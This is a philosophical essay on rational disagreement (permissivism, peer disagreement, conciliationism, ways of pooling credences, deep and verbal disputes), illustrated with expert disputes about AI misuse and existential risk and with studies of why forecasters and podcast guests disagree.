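Ferrari argues that they do disagree, based on what each attitude commits a person to. If Anna believes that the model helps novices, she has to treat that claim as true, keep believing it until she learns something that undermines her reasons, defend it against objections, and give it up if the objections succeed. Clara similarly has to keep her neutrality, defend it, and abandon it when good enough evidence comes in. For Ferrari, they disagree because neither could add the other's attitude to her own without a fault in her thinking.

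The argument doesn't cover everything people call suspending judgment. Ferrari himself allows for weaker kinds with fewer commitments, and Flamini (2024) argues that one thing we call suspension is compatible with belief. An example might be a judge who privately thinks the defendant did it but puts that opinion aside until the trial is over. If Clara is only doing that, she may agree with Anna.

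Anna and Clara might also have the same credence. Suppose both are 80% confident that the model helps novices. Anna counts that as believing it, while Clara, who wants to be 95% sure before she believes anything about biological weapons, suspends judgment. They would accept the same bets on the next trial. They differ over how much confidence belief requires, and no fact about the model could settle that. If Clara's credence is instead 50%, she and Anna disagree about the model in the ordinary way, and we don't need a theory of commitments to see it.

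Ferrari also says, less plausibly, that someone who believes a claim must regard suspending judgment on it as incorrect, though she needn't blame anyone for doing so. But Anna might want to say that Clara has read the same studies, weighed them sensibly, and reached a different but equally reasonable view.

### One rational answer or several?

Whether Anna can say this depends on a dispute over whether a body of evidence can support more than one rational attitude to the same claim. Permissivism is the view that it sometimes can, and uniqueness is the view that it never can.

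Defenders of uniqueness know that sensible people often seem to disagree. *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support* lists three explanations they can give: the people have different evidence, the evidence supports one imprecise attitude that includes both opinions, or someone has made a mistake.

The philosopher Roger White defends uniqueness with a thought experiment. Suppose Anna thinks the evidence permits her to believe either that the model is dangerous or that it isn't. She could study the evidence for a week and form one of these beliefs, or she could swallow one of two pills at random, each of which would give her a different one of them. Either way she would end up with a belief she considers permitted, so it isn't clear why she should bother to study. But obviously she should, and White takes this to count against permissivism.

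Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that Anna has her own standards for weighing evidence (for a Bayesian, her prior probabilities), and that having standards involves thinking they tend to lead to the truth. A random pill might give her a belief that her standards reject, or replace her standards with others that she trusts less. She can therefore refuse the pill and still admit that Boris's standards are rational. She can't give White a reason for trusting her own standards that doesn't depend on them, but Schoenfield points out that a defender of uniqueness can't do that either.

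This deals with the pills, but it leaves Anna in a slightly awkward position. She has to say that Boris's way of weighing evidence is just as rational as hers but less likely to get the right answer.

Schoenfield's positive case is partly about precision. Uniqueness seems to imply that there is exactly one rational credence in the claim that more than three hundred elephants exist, and that a person must see some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, before she may believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that any general principles of reasoning could produce such numbers. She also borrows the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence, since everyone brings a lifetime of it to a new question. Schoenfield accepts this for some disputes, but palaeontologists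 get most of their relevant evidence from the same books and papers. If everything else they knew were relevant too, a philosopher might claim to be better informed about dinosaurs because she had shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio.

In *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), a direct reply to White, Kelly also argues against uniqueness. He thinks uniqueness is most plausible when people can only believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment, and less so when they can choose among finely graded credences. That seems right, but the elephant and raven examples suggest only that evidence can permit small differences, such as between 61% and 62%. Permissivism would have to allow much larger differences to permit both Anna's 80% and Boris's 10%.

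Ginger Schultheis raises a newer objection. Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 40% to 60%, but nobody knows exactly where the limits are. Someone at 60% can be sure that 50% is rational but not that 60% is, so she seems to have a reason to move towards the middle. The same reasoning would apply to someone at 59%. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, thinks permissivists can block the argument, and that the outcome depends on whether people should be certain that their own credences are rational.

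Permissivism also affects what people should think when they discover where their opinions came from. Suppose Anna learned about AI at a software company, Boris spent ten years at a laboratory bench, and each would have had the other's opinion if they had swapped careers. Schoenfield contrasts this sort of discovery with learning that someone may have put a reasoning-impairing drug in your coffee. The possible drugging is a reason to lose confidence, because your belief may well be irrational. But if the evidence about the model permits both opinions, either career would have left Anna with a rational belief, so learning that her career influenced her gives her no reason to change her mind. A defender of uniqueness would say that at least one of the two careers leads people to misread this evidence, and that it could be hers.

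### When priors do most of the work

The choice between the two views matters most when evidence is sparse. Suppose Anna starts as if she had already seen four successes and one failure, so she is 80% confident that the next novice will succeed. Boris starts as if he had seen one success and four failures, so he is 20% confident. They then watch the same attempts, half of which succeed.

| Attempts they both watch | Anna's credence | Boris's credence | Gap in percentage points |
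|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 43 |
| 20 | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| 100 | 51% | 49% | 3 |

A permissivist who accepts both starting points must also accept that Anna, at 71%, and Boris, at 29%, are both rational after two attempts. A defender of uniqueness says that at most one of them began with the right prior. But after only two attempts, neither can offer the other much that would settle which prior, if either, is right. After 100 attempts, their estimates are so close that the question hardly matters.

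They converge only because they agree about what the observations mean. If Boris thinks that written tests reveal nothing about laboratory work, a hundred more written tests won't bring his view any closer to Anna's.

On either view, Anna and Boris disagree about the model. Permissivism allows both of them to be rational, but it can't make both of them right, since how much the model helps novices doesn't depend on who is judging. It does change what they can accuse each other of. If uniqueness is true, Anna can say that Boris has misjudged how far the evidence supports the claim, and they can argue about that as well. If permissivism is true, she may have to grant that he has reasoned properly and try to persuade him with new evidence. (Schoenfield notes that it is a separate question what they should do on learning that they differ.)

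Uniqueness also provides the best argument that balanced evidence leaves nothing to disagree about. If the evidence permits only suspending judgment, and Anna and Boris both do so, they no longer have opposing beliefs about the claim. But they first have to agree that the evidence is balanced, and people with different priors may not. Even if they agree, they may still have different expectations about the next three novices.

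### A range instead of a number

A single probability doesn't show how little evidence is behind it. Some philosophers therefore allow a person to have an imprecise credence, such as "between 25% and 75%". We can picture a committee in her head whose members start with different priors and learn from the same observations. Her credence is the range from the lowest member's credence to the highest.

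Suppose the committee contains every prior worth two observations, from two failures to two successes. If she then sees one success and one failure, her range is 25% to 75%. If she instead sees 50 of each, it is 49% to 51%. Both ranges centre on 50%, but the second is much narrower. Peden defends a related way of measuring the weight of evidence, by how imprecise a person's probabilities are. Joyce would probably disagree, because he takes a wide range to show that the evidence is unspecific, which he distinguishes from how much evidence there is.

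White and Aron Vallinder object that such a committee can get stuck. If it includes every possible prior, one member started with the equivalent of one success and a million failures, and another started with the reverse. After three successes, the first is still close to 0% and the second is still close to 100%. However many novices succeed, some member will have started with a prior too extreme for those successes to move much, so the person's range never narrows and she never learns anything.

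The natural reply is to exclude the most stubborn members from the committee, as the limit of two observations does. Under that limit, the range for someone who has seen one success and one failure moves from 25–75% to 57–86% after three more successes.

*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* raises a difficulty for such replies. Evidentialists want beliefs to reflect only the evidence, and some of them adopted imprecise credences for that reason, but the paper notes that the ways of escaping the problem seem to conflict with evidentialism again. Nothing observed about the model supports setting the limit at two observations rather than ten. With a limit of ten, one success and one failure would give a range of 8% to 92%.

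This is a serious objection to the claim that imprecise credences reflect only the evidence. It matters less to someone who only wants to report how little she knows. Her choice of limit makes a big difference only when evidence is sparse. After 50 successes and 50 failures, for example, raising the limit from two to ten widens the range to just 45–55%. She can also tell people which limit she used.

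Ranges also make better sense of cases like Laksha's, where doctors find the choice between surgery and medication too close to call. If the evidence for the two treatments were exactly equal, one mildly encouraging case report about surgery would tip the balance towards it. Her colleagues would more likely still say the choice was too close to call. A range can explain this, because if their credence that surgery is better rises from 40–60% to 41–61%, it still includes 50%.

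### The same argument, or different ones

People who say the evidence is balanced often mean only that they can't tell which side has the better case. Sometimes they can see that neither side has a better case, because both are using the same argument.

Suppose nobody has tested the model. Anna says nobody has shown it to be safe, so it is dangerous. Boris says nobody has shown it to be dangerous, so it is safe. If they have no other arguments, both are arguing from ignorance, and any objection to one applies to the other. If Boris objects that a lack of proof means little when nobody has looked, he refutes his own argument too. Like Hermogenes' two rich husbands, they still contradict each other, but neither can give the other a reason to change sides. They would do better to test the model.

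Now suppose Anna and Boris have different arguments. Anna cites written tests, and both agree that the results are three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. Boris cites a laboratory trial, and both agree that its result is three times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous. If they both started with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, they end at 50%.

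Then someone discovers that the model's training data included many of the written questions and their answers. Anna and Boris agree that the test results are now only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't, and their credence falls to 33%. If someone had instead discovered that the trial's volunteers hardly used the model, and this had weakened the trial's evidence by the same amount, their credence would have risen to 67%.

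Anna and Boris can therefore agree that their evidence is balanced today and still have plenty to argue about, because a fault in the tests needn't be a fault in the trial. Each has a reason to look for faults in the other's evidence, though they may not find any. Laksha's colleagues may also have nothing left to argue about if they have already checked the studies on both treatments as carefully as they can. But they had to compare the studies to find that out, whereas Anna and Boris's appeals to ignorance were bound to cancel out from the start.

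## Should equally informed experts move towards each other's view?

Anna and Boris might share all their evidence about the new model, check it for faults, and still end up at 80% and 10%. Each then also knows that somebody equally well informed has reached a very different conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how much that should change their estimates.

Philosophers call two people peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally likely to judge it correctly. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the standard example. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. One works out in his head that they owe $43 each, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks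 both should become less confident in their own answers and treat the two as roughly equally likely.

### The case for moving

Conciliationism is the view that people should move towards peers who disagree with them. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends a strong version called the equal weight view, on which you should think yourself no more likely to be right than a peer who disagrees with you. Feldman similarly argues that if two equally careful people have reviewed the same information and reached opposite conclusions, both should suspend judgment.

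Elga argues from an example in which two friends watch a series of horse races and think they are equally good at seeing which horse crossed the line first. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right whenever they disagreed, after 100 disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30. She could then conclude, without checking any results, that she was the better judge. Elga finds this reasoning absurd, even if she really is the better judge.

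Christensen adds that people who disagree must judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute. He imagines two weather forecasters with the same training, data and track record, one of whom puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. The first forecaster can't say, "The data support 55%, so she must have made the mistake," because she could use the same argument against him. Instead, he could ask who he would have said was more likely to be wrong in a disagreement before either of them looked at the data.

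This still lets people discount some opinions. If a mother is sure that her son is the best violinist in his school, we can doubt her, whatever we think of his playing, because parents tend to overrate their children. Likewise, Anna could discount Boris's view of the model if he had badly misjudged several earlier trials, but not on the grounds that he puts too little trust in written tests, since that is what they are arguing about.

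The condition seems to give the wrong result if the second diner says they owe $450 each, which is more than the whole bill, because nobody should take that figure as seriously as $43. Christensen replies that checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second diner has evidently not done it. Elga would have the first diner ask himself in advance who would probably be right if they disagreed *and* the second diner's answer struck him as insane. Neither explanation depends on redoing the division.

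### Reasons to stay put

Philosophers who think people may often keep their opinions when others disagree are called steadfast. Some of them think everyone may give their own judgment extra weight. Richard Foley, for example, thinks I have to trust my own faculties, and that a stranger's opinion stops giving me a reason to believe it when it conflicts with mine. Christensen replies with an example in which our watches are equally good, but mine shows 4:10 and yours shows 4:20. The disagreement is evidence that your watch is fast, but it is just as much evidence that mine is slow, and it makes no difference which one I am wearing.

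A better steadfast argument appeals to the evidence. In earlier work, Thomas Kelly held that whoever has in fact judged the evidence correctly may keep their view, while the other person should revise theirs. He retreats from this position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* because of cases like that of a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another. Each independently declares it unsound. They are all wrong, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain that the proof is sound.

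Kelly still rejects the equal weight view. Suppose one person has a credence of 80%, her peer has 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Splitting the difference takes them both to 50%, as it would whatever the evidence supported. Kelly finds it strange that evidence should stop mattering once people have reacted to it. He also describes two peers at 70% and 90% whose evidence supports only 30%. On the equal weight view, 80% becomes the reasonable credence for both once they learn each other's credences, although neither had a good reason for anything so high.

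On Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, people should consider both the original evidence and how their peers reacted to it. If one peer reads strong evidence correctly and another misreads it, both should end up between the correct credence and 50%. There is no fixed formula for weighing the two kinds of evidence, because sometimes the original evidence is much stronger than the opinions about it, and sometimes the reverse. This view easily handles the case of the friend who answers $450, since the diners' knowledge of the total bill is much stronger evidence than the friend's opinion.

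Kelly seems to be right about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to follow in practice, because Anna and Boris each think they are the one who read it correctly. Kelly replies that peers can examine each other's reasoning, and that hearing a bad argument is in a sense witnessing the mistake. This helps if Boris has miscounted the participants in a trial, but much less if he and Anna accept the same considerations and weigh them differently, as Christensen's forecasters might. In that case, moving some way towards each other looks like the safer policy.

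### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

Many able philosophers reject conciliationism. A conciliationist who regards them as peers should therefore become less confident in it, which gives her less reason to move towards her peers' views on other questions.

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argues that conciliationism, the view that equally informed people should move towards each other's view, can give incoherent advice. If a peer favours another way of responding to disagreement, conciliationism requires its followers both to move towards that method and to go on responding as conciliationists. He concludes that this refutes the fully general view. He keeps a partial version, on which people should give ground on most subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

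To show that this exception isn't arbitrary, Elga compares it to a magazine that rates both toasters and consumer magazines, and always ranks itself first among the magazines. The editors could reply that they can't consistently recommend one toaster while saying that a magazine recommending a different one gives better advice.

Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, isn't persuaded that there is any independent reason to exempt conciliationism from its own advice. The exemption does look suspicious, because if people should conciliate because they make mistakes, they surely make mistakes about the theory of disagreement at least as often as they do about restaurant bills. Gausselin, in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, raises a related problem that most of the proposed solutions don't address, and *No Hope for Conciliationism* argues that the view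 permanently undermines itself. On the other side, *More hope for conciliationism* separates out the broader question of whether evidence of our own errors should affect our beliefs at all, and argues that if it should, some conciliatory view probably follows.

Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that he is probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be." That is awkward, but it doesn't show that the view is false, since a claim can be true even if too many sensible people currently reject it for anyone to be sure of it. Anna and Boris don't have to wait for philosophers to agree, because on Kelly's view, as on Elga's, both diners should give up their confidence when the answers are $43 and $45.

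### When there is little else to go on

On Kelly's view, other people's opinions matter most when there is little direct evidence. Suppose Anna has seen two novices use the model, one of whom succeeded, so her credence that the next will succeed is 50%. Boris says 20%. She gives his opinion as much weight as ten observed attempts, so it counts as two successes and eight failures. Adding these to her own observations gives 3 successes in 12, and she moves to 25%. If she had seen 100 novices, 50 of whom succeeded, the same opinion would move her only to 47% (52 in 110).

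But if Boris has seen only the same two novices as Anna, he has no more data to offer her, only a second interpretation of hers. That can still be useful, because he may have noticed that the successful novice had a textbook open. However, ten experts who have all read the same two studies can't learn from one another what a third study would find. Boris's opinion deserves as much weight as ten attempts only if it draws on something Anna lacks, such as years of lab experience that he can't fully put into words. In that case they weren't equally well informed, and she is learning from his experience as well as his judgment.

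### Where the middle is

Two people who decide to move towards each other's view also need to decide where to end up. Kelly interprets the equal weight view as an ordinary average, which is only one kind of average. On his interpretation, an agnostic with a credence of 50% that God exists and an atheist with 10% should both move to 30%. Elga says that his view doesn't in general call for simple averaging, partly because someone may be a peer on one subject and not on another.

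One expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.10% and another at 25%, roughly where two groups of forecasters started in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. If they take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, they get about 12.6%. They could instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which are 999 to 1 against a catastrophe for the first expert and 3 to 1 against for the second. That mean is the square root of 999 × 3, or about 55, and odds of 55 to 1 against are a probability of about 1.8%.

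For any two credences p and q, the second method gives:

pooled odds = √[ p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q) ]

| The two credences | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.10% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.001% and 25% | 12.5% | 0.18% |
| 0% and 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

Both methods treat the experts equally, though in different senses. The arithmetic mean moves each expert's credence by the same number of percentage points, which halves one and multiplies the other by about 125. The geometric mean changes each expert's odds by the same factor, about 18.

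The arithmetic mean is correct if Anna thinks that only one of the experts has assessed the question properly and that each is equally likely to be that one. For her, the right credence is then equally likely to be 0.10% or 25%, which averages to 12.55%. This is close to how Elga describes peers.

Arithmetic means also stay consistent when probabilities are added. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance to a catastrophe through misuse and 20% to one through an AI takeover, and another gives 20% and 1%. They agree that the total is 21%, assuming the two can't both happen. The arithmetic mean is 10.5% for each kind, which also totals 21%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 4.8% for each kind, or less than 10% in total.

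A different advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same answer whether the experts pool their credences before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose both learn of a test result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. With the geometric mean they get about 15% in either order. With the arithmetic mean they get 59% if they pool first and 39% if they update first, and it seems wrong for the answer to depend on the order.

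A defender of the arithmetic mean can explain the difference. The second expert thought the test result much more likely than the first did, so the result is also evidence that she understands the question better. Updating first also gives 59% if the weights on their opinions change from 50–50 to about 76–24 in her favour, but then the experts no longer have equal weight.

The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same odds and each is equally likely to be too high or too low by some multiple. But it is extremely sensitive to small numbers. If one expert's estimate changes from 0.1% to 0.001%, the pooled answer falls by a factor of ten, though few people could defend the difference between those two estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe, which range from 0% to almost 100%. A single 0% would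 make the geometric mean zero even if everyone else said 25%.

The better method therefore depends on how we think the experts went wrong, and we can't infer that from their being peers. If both agreed to adopt a midpoint between their views but calculated it by different methods, one would still think a catastrophe seven times as likely as the other did.

### Can people arguing about AI recognise their peers?

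Elga argues that we can accept the equal weight view without giving up nearly every controversial opinion, even though intelligent people disagree about all of them. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Even if Ann ignores her own reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions. She therefore doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, and doesn't count her as a peer.

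One could object that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of connected questions, since Beth disagrees with her about all of them. Elga replies that after setting aside so much, Ann would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgment, so the equal weight view would offer her no guidance. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* agrees with Elga, against Christensen, that people can't decide who their peers are from a neutral standpoint.

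Elga doesn't discuss AI, but arguments about catastrophe are tied to other disputed questions in much the same way. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone in the first camp will probably think that people in the second are also wrong about how models pursue goals, how far tests can be trusted, and whether developers could correct their mistakes in time. Each camp then has a reason to doubt the other's reliability. This makes it too easy to dismiss critics, though Elga insists that we should still listen to their arguments, because he is discussing only how much the mere fact of disagreement should change our views.

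The camps may also not be equally well informed. Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the survey found that their disagreement comes partly from unequal exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. If so, the experts who know less about those ideas should read more before either camp moves towards the other's view. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so we can't assume that the reading caused all the worry.

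Anna and Boris are in a better position because their question is narrower. They could each predict how many novices will succeed in the next several trials and compare their scores, as Christensen's forecasters do. After enough trials, they would know whether they were peers on that kind of question, whatever they thought about AI in general, but nobody can build a similar record on catastrophes.

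### How many opinions are there?

Even when experts are genuine peers, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. Kelly concludes that he should give much less weight to how many philosophers are on each side. A student who believes something because her teacher does may be reliable if the teacher is good, but her opinion adds no evidence to the teacher's.

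Suppose eight experts are each right 70% of the time about whether a model is dangerous. Five say it is harmless and three say it is dangerous. If they judged independently, someone who started at 50% should become 84% confident that it is harmless. But if the five all took their view from the same teacher, they count as one opinion against three, and that person should be only 16% confident that it is harmless.

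This can happen even if the experts have never met. Two people with the same training may be bound to react to a study in the same way, in which case learning that both did is hardly more informative than learning that one did. Boris may find that nearly every virologist he knows agrees with him, and Anna may find the same among software testers, but neither should become much more confident as a result.

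Money can also push many opinions in one direction. If most of the people who call a model safe hold shares in its developer, Christensen's principle permits giving their opinions less weight, because their shareholdings are independent of the dispute about the model. The same applies to people who raise funds by warning about AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10–25% while continuing to build AI. These estimates are hard to dismiss as ordinary salesmanship, since one might expect company heads to reassure the public, though a warning that a product may be immensely powerful could also attract investors. A financial interest is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but it doesn't show that her arguments are wrong.

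### Deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that some disagreements have no rational resolution. Ordinarily, people who argue share many beliefs and agree on how to settle the point between them. In a deep disagreement, they differ over the underlying principles that determine what counts as a good reason. In the abortion debate, one of his examples, two people can accept the same biology, reason consistently and have no special bias, and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Fogelin thought they could try to persuade each other, but could not argue in the usual sense because they had no shared principles to start from.

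Feldman again replies that both can suspend judgment. That works only if they agree that suspending judgment is the right response, and people who differ about what counts as evidence may not. Andrew Lugg's reply seems better. He argued that people can build common ground during a discussion and needn't have it all before they start. Two people who disagree about abortion will agree about many other things, some of which may turn out to be relevant.

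The rhetoric scholar David Zarefsky has suggested ways to keep arguing when a disagreement is deep. One is to point out an inconsistency between what the other side says and what it accepts or does elsewhere. Suppose someone refuses to give any probability to an AI catastrophe because nothing like it has ever happened. An opponent could ask whether he would board a new type of spacecraft on its first flight, and what he would want to know beforehand. Another way is to include the disputed proposal in a larger package that both sides can support for different reasons. A person who fears catastrophe and one who cares only about fraud might both want developers to report security breaches.

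People in a dispute can also borrow a standard from another field, such as the way engineers judge the safety of a reactor design that has never failed, or they can describe the problem in different terms. Zarefsky adds that people sometimes settle under time pressure, because they are exhausted or the matter has become urgent. Exhaustion ends the argument but does not give anyone a reason to change her mind, as borrowing a standard or exposing an inconsistency can.

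A dispute can last a long time without being deep. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, but throughout that time people who guessed differently about it could have agreed on what would count as a proof. Disputes about AI may last because nobody has run the right trial, or because the question concerns the year 2100. A large gap between credences doesn't show that a dispute is deep either. Anna's and Boris's credences are far apart, but both would accept a good enough laboratory trial as evidence about novices.

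It would be better to ask each side separately what result would change its mind, and then whether the other side agrees that this result would matter. If both name the same kind of result, the dispute probably isn't deep, however bitter it is. If they don't, the two sides should ask why. Boris, for example, may distrust written tests because he thinks they predict laboratory work badly, and researchers can check that by comparing people's test scores with their later results in the laboratory.

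The person who won't assign a probability to an unprecedented event is more likely to have a deep disagreement with Anna. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists different standards of evidence as one source of disagreement about AI risk, including the view that it is invalid to put a probability on AI doom. More data about today's models wouldn't directly settle whether that view is right. But if he drops the rule when Anna mentions the spacecraft, he was less committed to it than he sounded. If he also applies it to spacecraft, pandemics and financial crashes, and accepts the consequences, they probably disagree about principles.

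People can also change their standards after seeing a result. If Boris approved a trial's design but then rejects the trial because the novices did well, Anna may suspect that no evidence would ever move him. She can test this by asking whether he would have raised the same objection if the novices had failed. If so, he may have found a real fault that they both missed. Otherwise, he is being stubborn, which is a much more common cause of long arguments than disagreement about first principles.

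## What do people who argue about AI risk actually disagree about?

Anna and Boris have been arguing about one model and one kind of user. Most public arguments about AI are about much larger claims, such as "AI is an existential risk", and the people who accept or reject that claim often don't say what they mean by it. Some of them may be having only a verbal dispute, in which people seem to disagree because they use a word differently.

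### Barring the contested word

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal disputes*, offers a way to check whether a disagreement is genuine. The quick version is to ask whether the parties would still disagree about a sentence if they agreed on what the disputed word meant. People who agreed on what "planet" means would agree about whether Pluto is one, but they could agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

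In the more careful version, the parties stop using the word and look for a new sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original argument. If they find one, they have a real disagreement. If they can't, the dispute was probably only verbal, and Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response would be to declare it over.

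Suppose Anna says that AI is an existential risk, Boris says it isn't, and they agree to stop using the phrase. Anna now says that AI systems will probably end up running the world permanently, though billions of people may live comfortably under them. Boris says that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. If each accepts what the other has said, they were arguing only about whether losing control of the world counts as an existential catastrophe. If Boris thinks people will stay in charge, they really disagree about what will happen, which the phrase had obscured. They also need to specify dates, because Anna may be thinking of the next thousand years and Boris of the years before 2100.

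They may also have to bar the word "risk". *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a hypothetical die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. A reasonable answer is 1/6 if the question is how confident to be that a star *will* come up, and 4/6 if the question is whether one *could*. Similarly, Boris might say that AI won't destroy humanity and Anna that it could, when both are describing the same uncertainty.

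Chalmers grants in *Verbal Disputes* that people sometimes have a serious practical reason to argue about what a word covers. For example, if a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can "meaningfully help" a novice, it matters whether the phrase covers a novice who gets further with the model's help but still fails.

*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that the method assumes we control what our words mean and lacks a theory of topics. The objection about topics has some merit. If Boris replaces a sentence about who runs the world with one about economic output, Anna may say he has changed the subject, and the method gives them no way to decide whether he has. The method still gives them a more definite sentence to argue about.

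### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, revised in September 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used AI models to apply a similar test to public arguments about AI. The arguments came from almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. The models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

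This produced 1,943 conclusions. The arguments for 76% of them relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated, which the models filled in by assuming that the guest was being coherent. Guests left value judgments unstated most often (42.5% of the time), followed by definitions (39.7%).

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments. Both accepted 196 of them without reservation, and neither found anything invented. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by the models, and they didn't check the next step, in which the models classified who disagreed with whom.

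For that step, the models paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and checked whether the same person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises on which the two speakers differed. They labeled a difference a root if it didn't depend on any of the others.

| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs that contradict each other | Roots about causes | Roots about forecasts | Roots about facts |
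|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
| Employment | 2,358 | 36.9% | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% |

Three-quarters of the opposed pairs on relationships don't contradict each other. Someone can think that chatbots comfort people who have nobody to talk to and also worry that other people will neglect their friends for chatbots. About a third of the guests' actual disagreements about relationships concern values. Eugenia Kuyda, for example, said that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measured reductions, but he prefers human company. If they stopped using words like "connection", they would still disagree about how much an artificial companion is worth.

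On existential risk, value judgments account for only 11.1% of the roots and definitions for about 4%, so if the models are right, few of these disputes are merely verbal. Facts make up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments but only 19.0% of the roots, so the guests argue less about the present state of the world than about what will happen and why.

One of the pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun said that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards along the way, as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy said that nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of a superintelligent system, any more than someone can build a perpetual motion machine. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but the models found seven differences between them and traced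 these to three underlying disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures is evidence about a disaster that allows no second chance.

The two conclusions in this pair, as the models worded them, may be compatible, so taking the 82% figure at face value is risky. Nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash again, yet most people think that risk is manageable. Koçak and colleagues say they tuned this step to miss as few disagreements as possible, so it may well count some pairs that don't disagree. In 49 of the pairs on existential risk, the models then found no premise that divided the speakers. The contrast between topics is more trustworthy than any single percentage, since the models applied the same test to all three topics.

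The share of factual differences may be too low, because most of the paired guests never met and could hardly answer claims they hadn't heard. For example, LeCun also said that language models give no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine or library provides. That is close to Boris's view, and Anna would dispute the facts. But Yampolskiy's argument doesn't mention it, so the models recorded no difference. In a real conversation, the guests might have resolved some of their differences and discovered others.

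The number of pairs is also a little misleading, because all 9,182 come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one odd remark can turn up in a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and forecasts' share of the roots was still between 11 and 19 percentage points higher than their share of the premises. Resampling can't correct for the choice of guests, who were all people one host wanted to interview. The scheme also has no separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence, as its designers acknowledge, so it can't show how many of these disagreements are deep.

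### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which, according to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. The AI experts thought extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did, and although the two groups could answer each other, neither persuaded the other much. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

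The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and the community has long worried about AI. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

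They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

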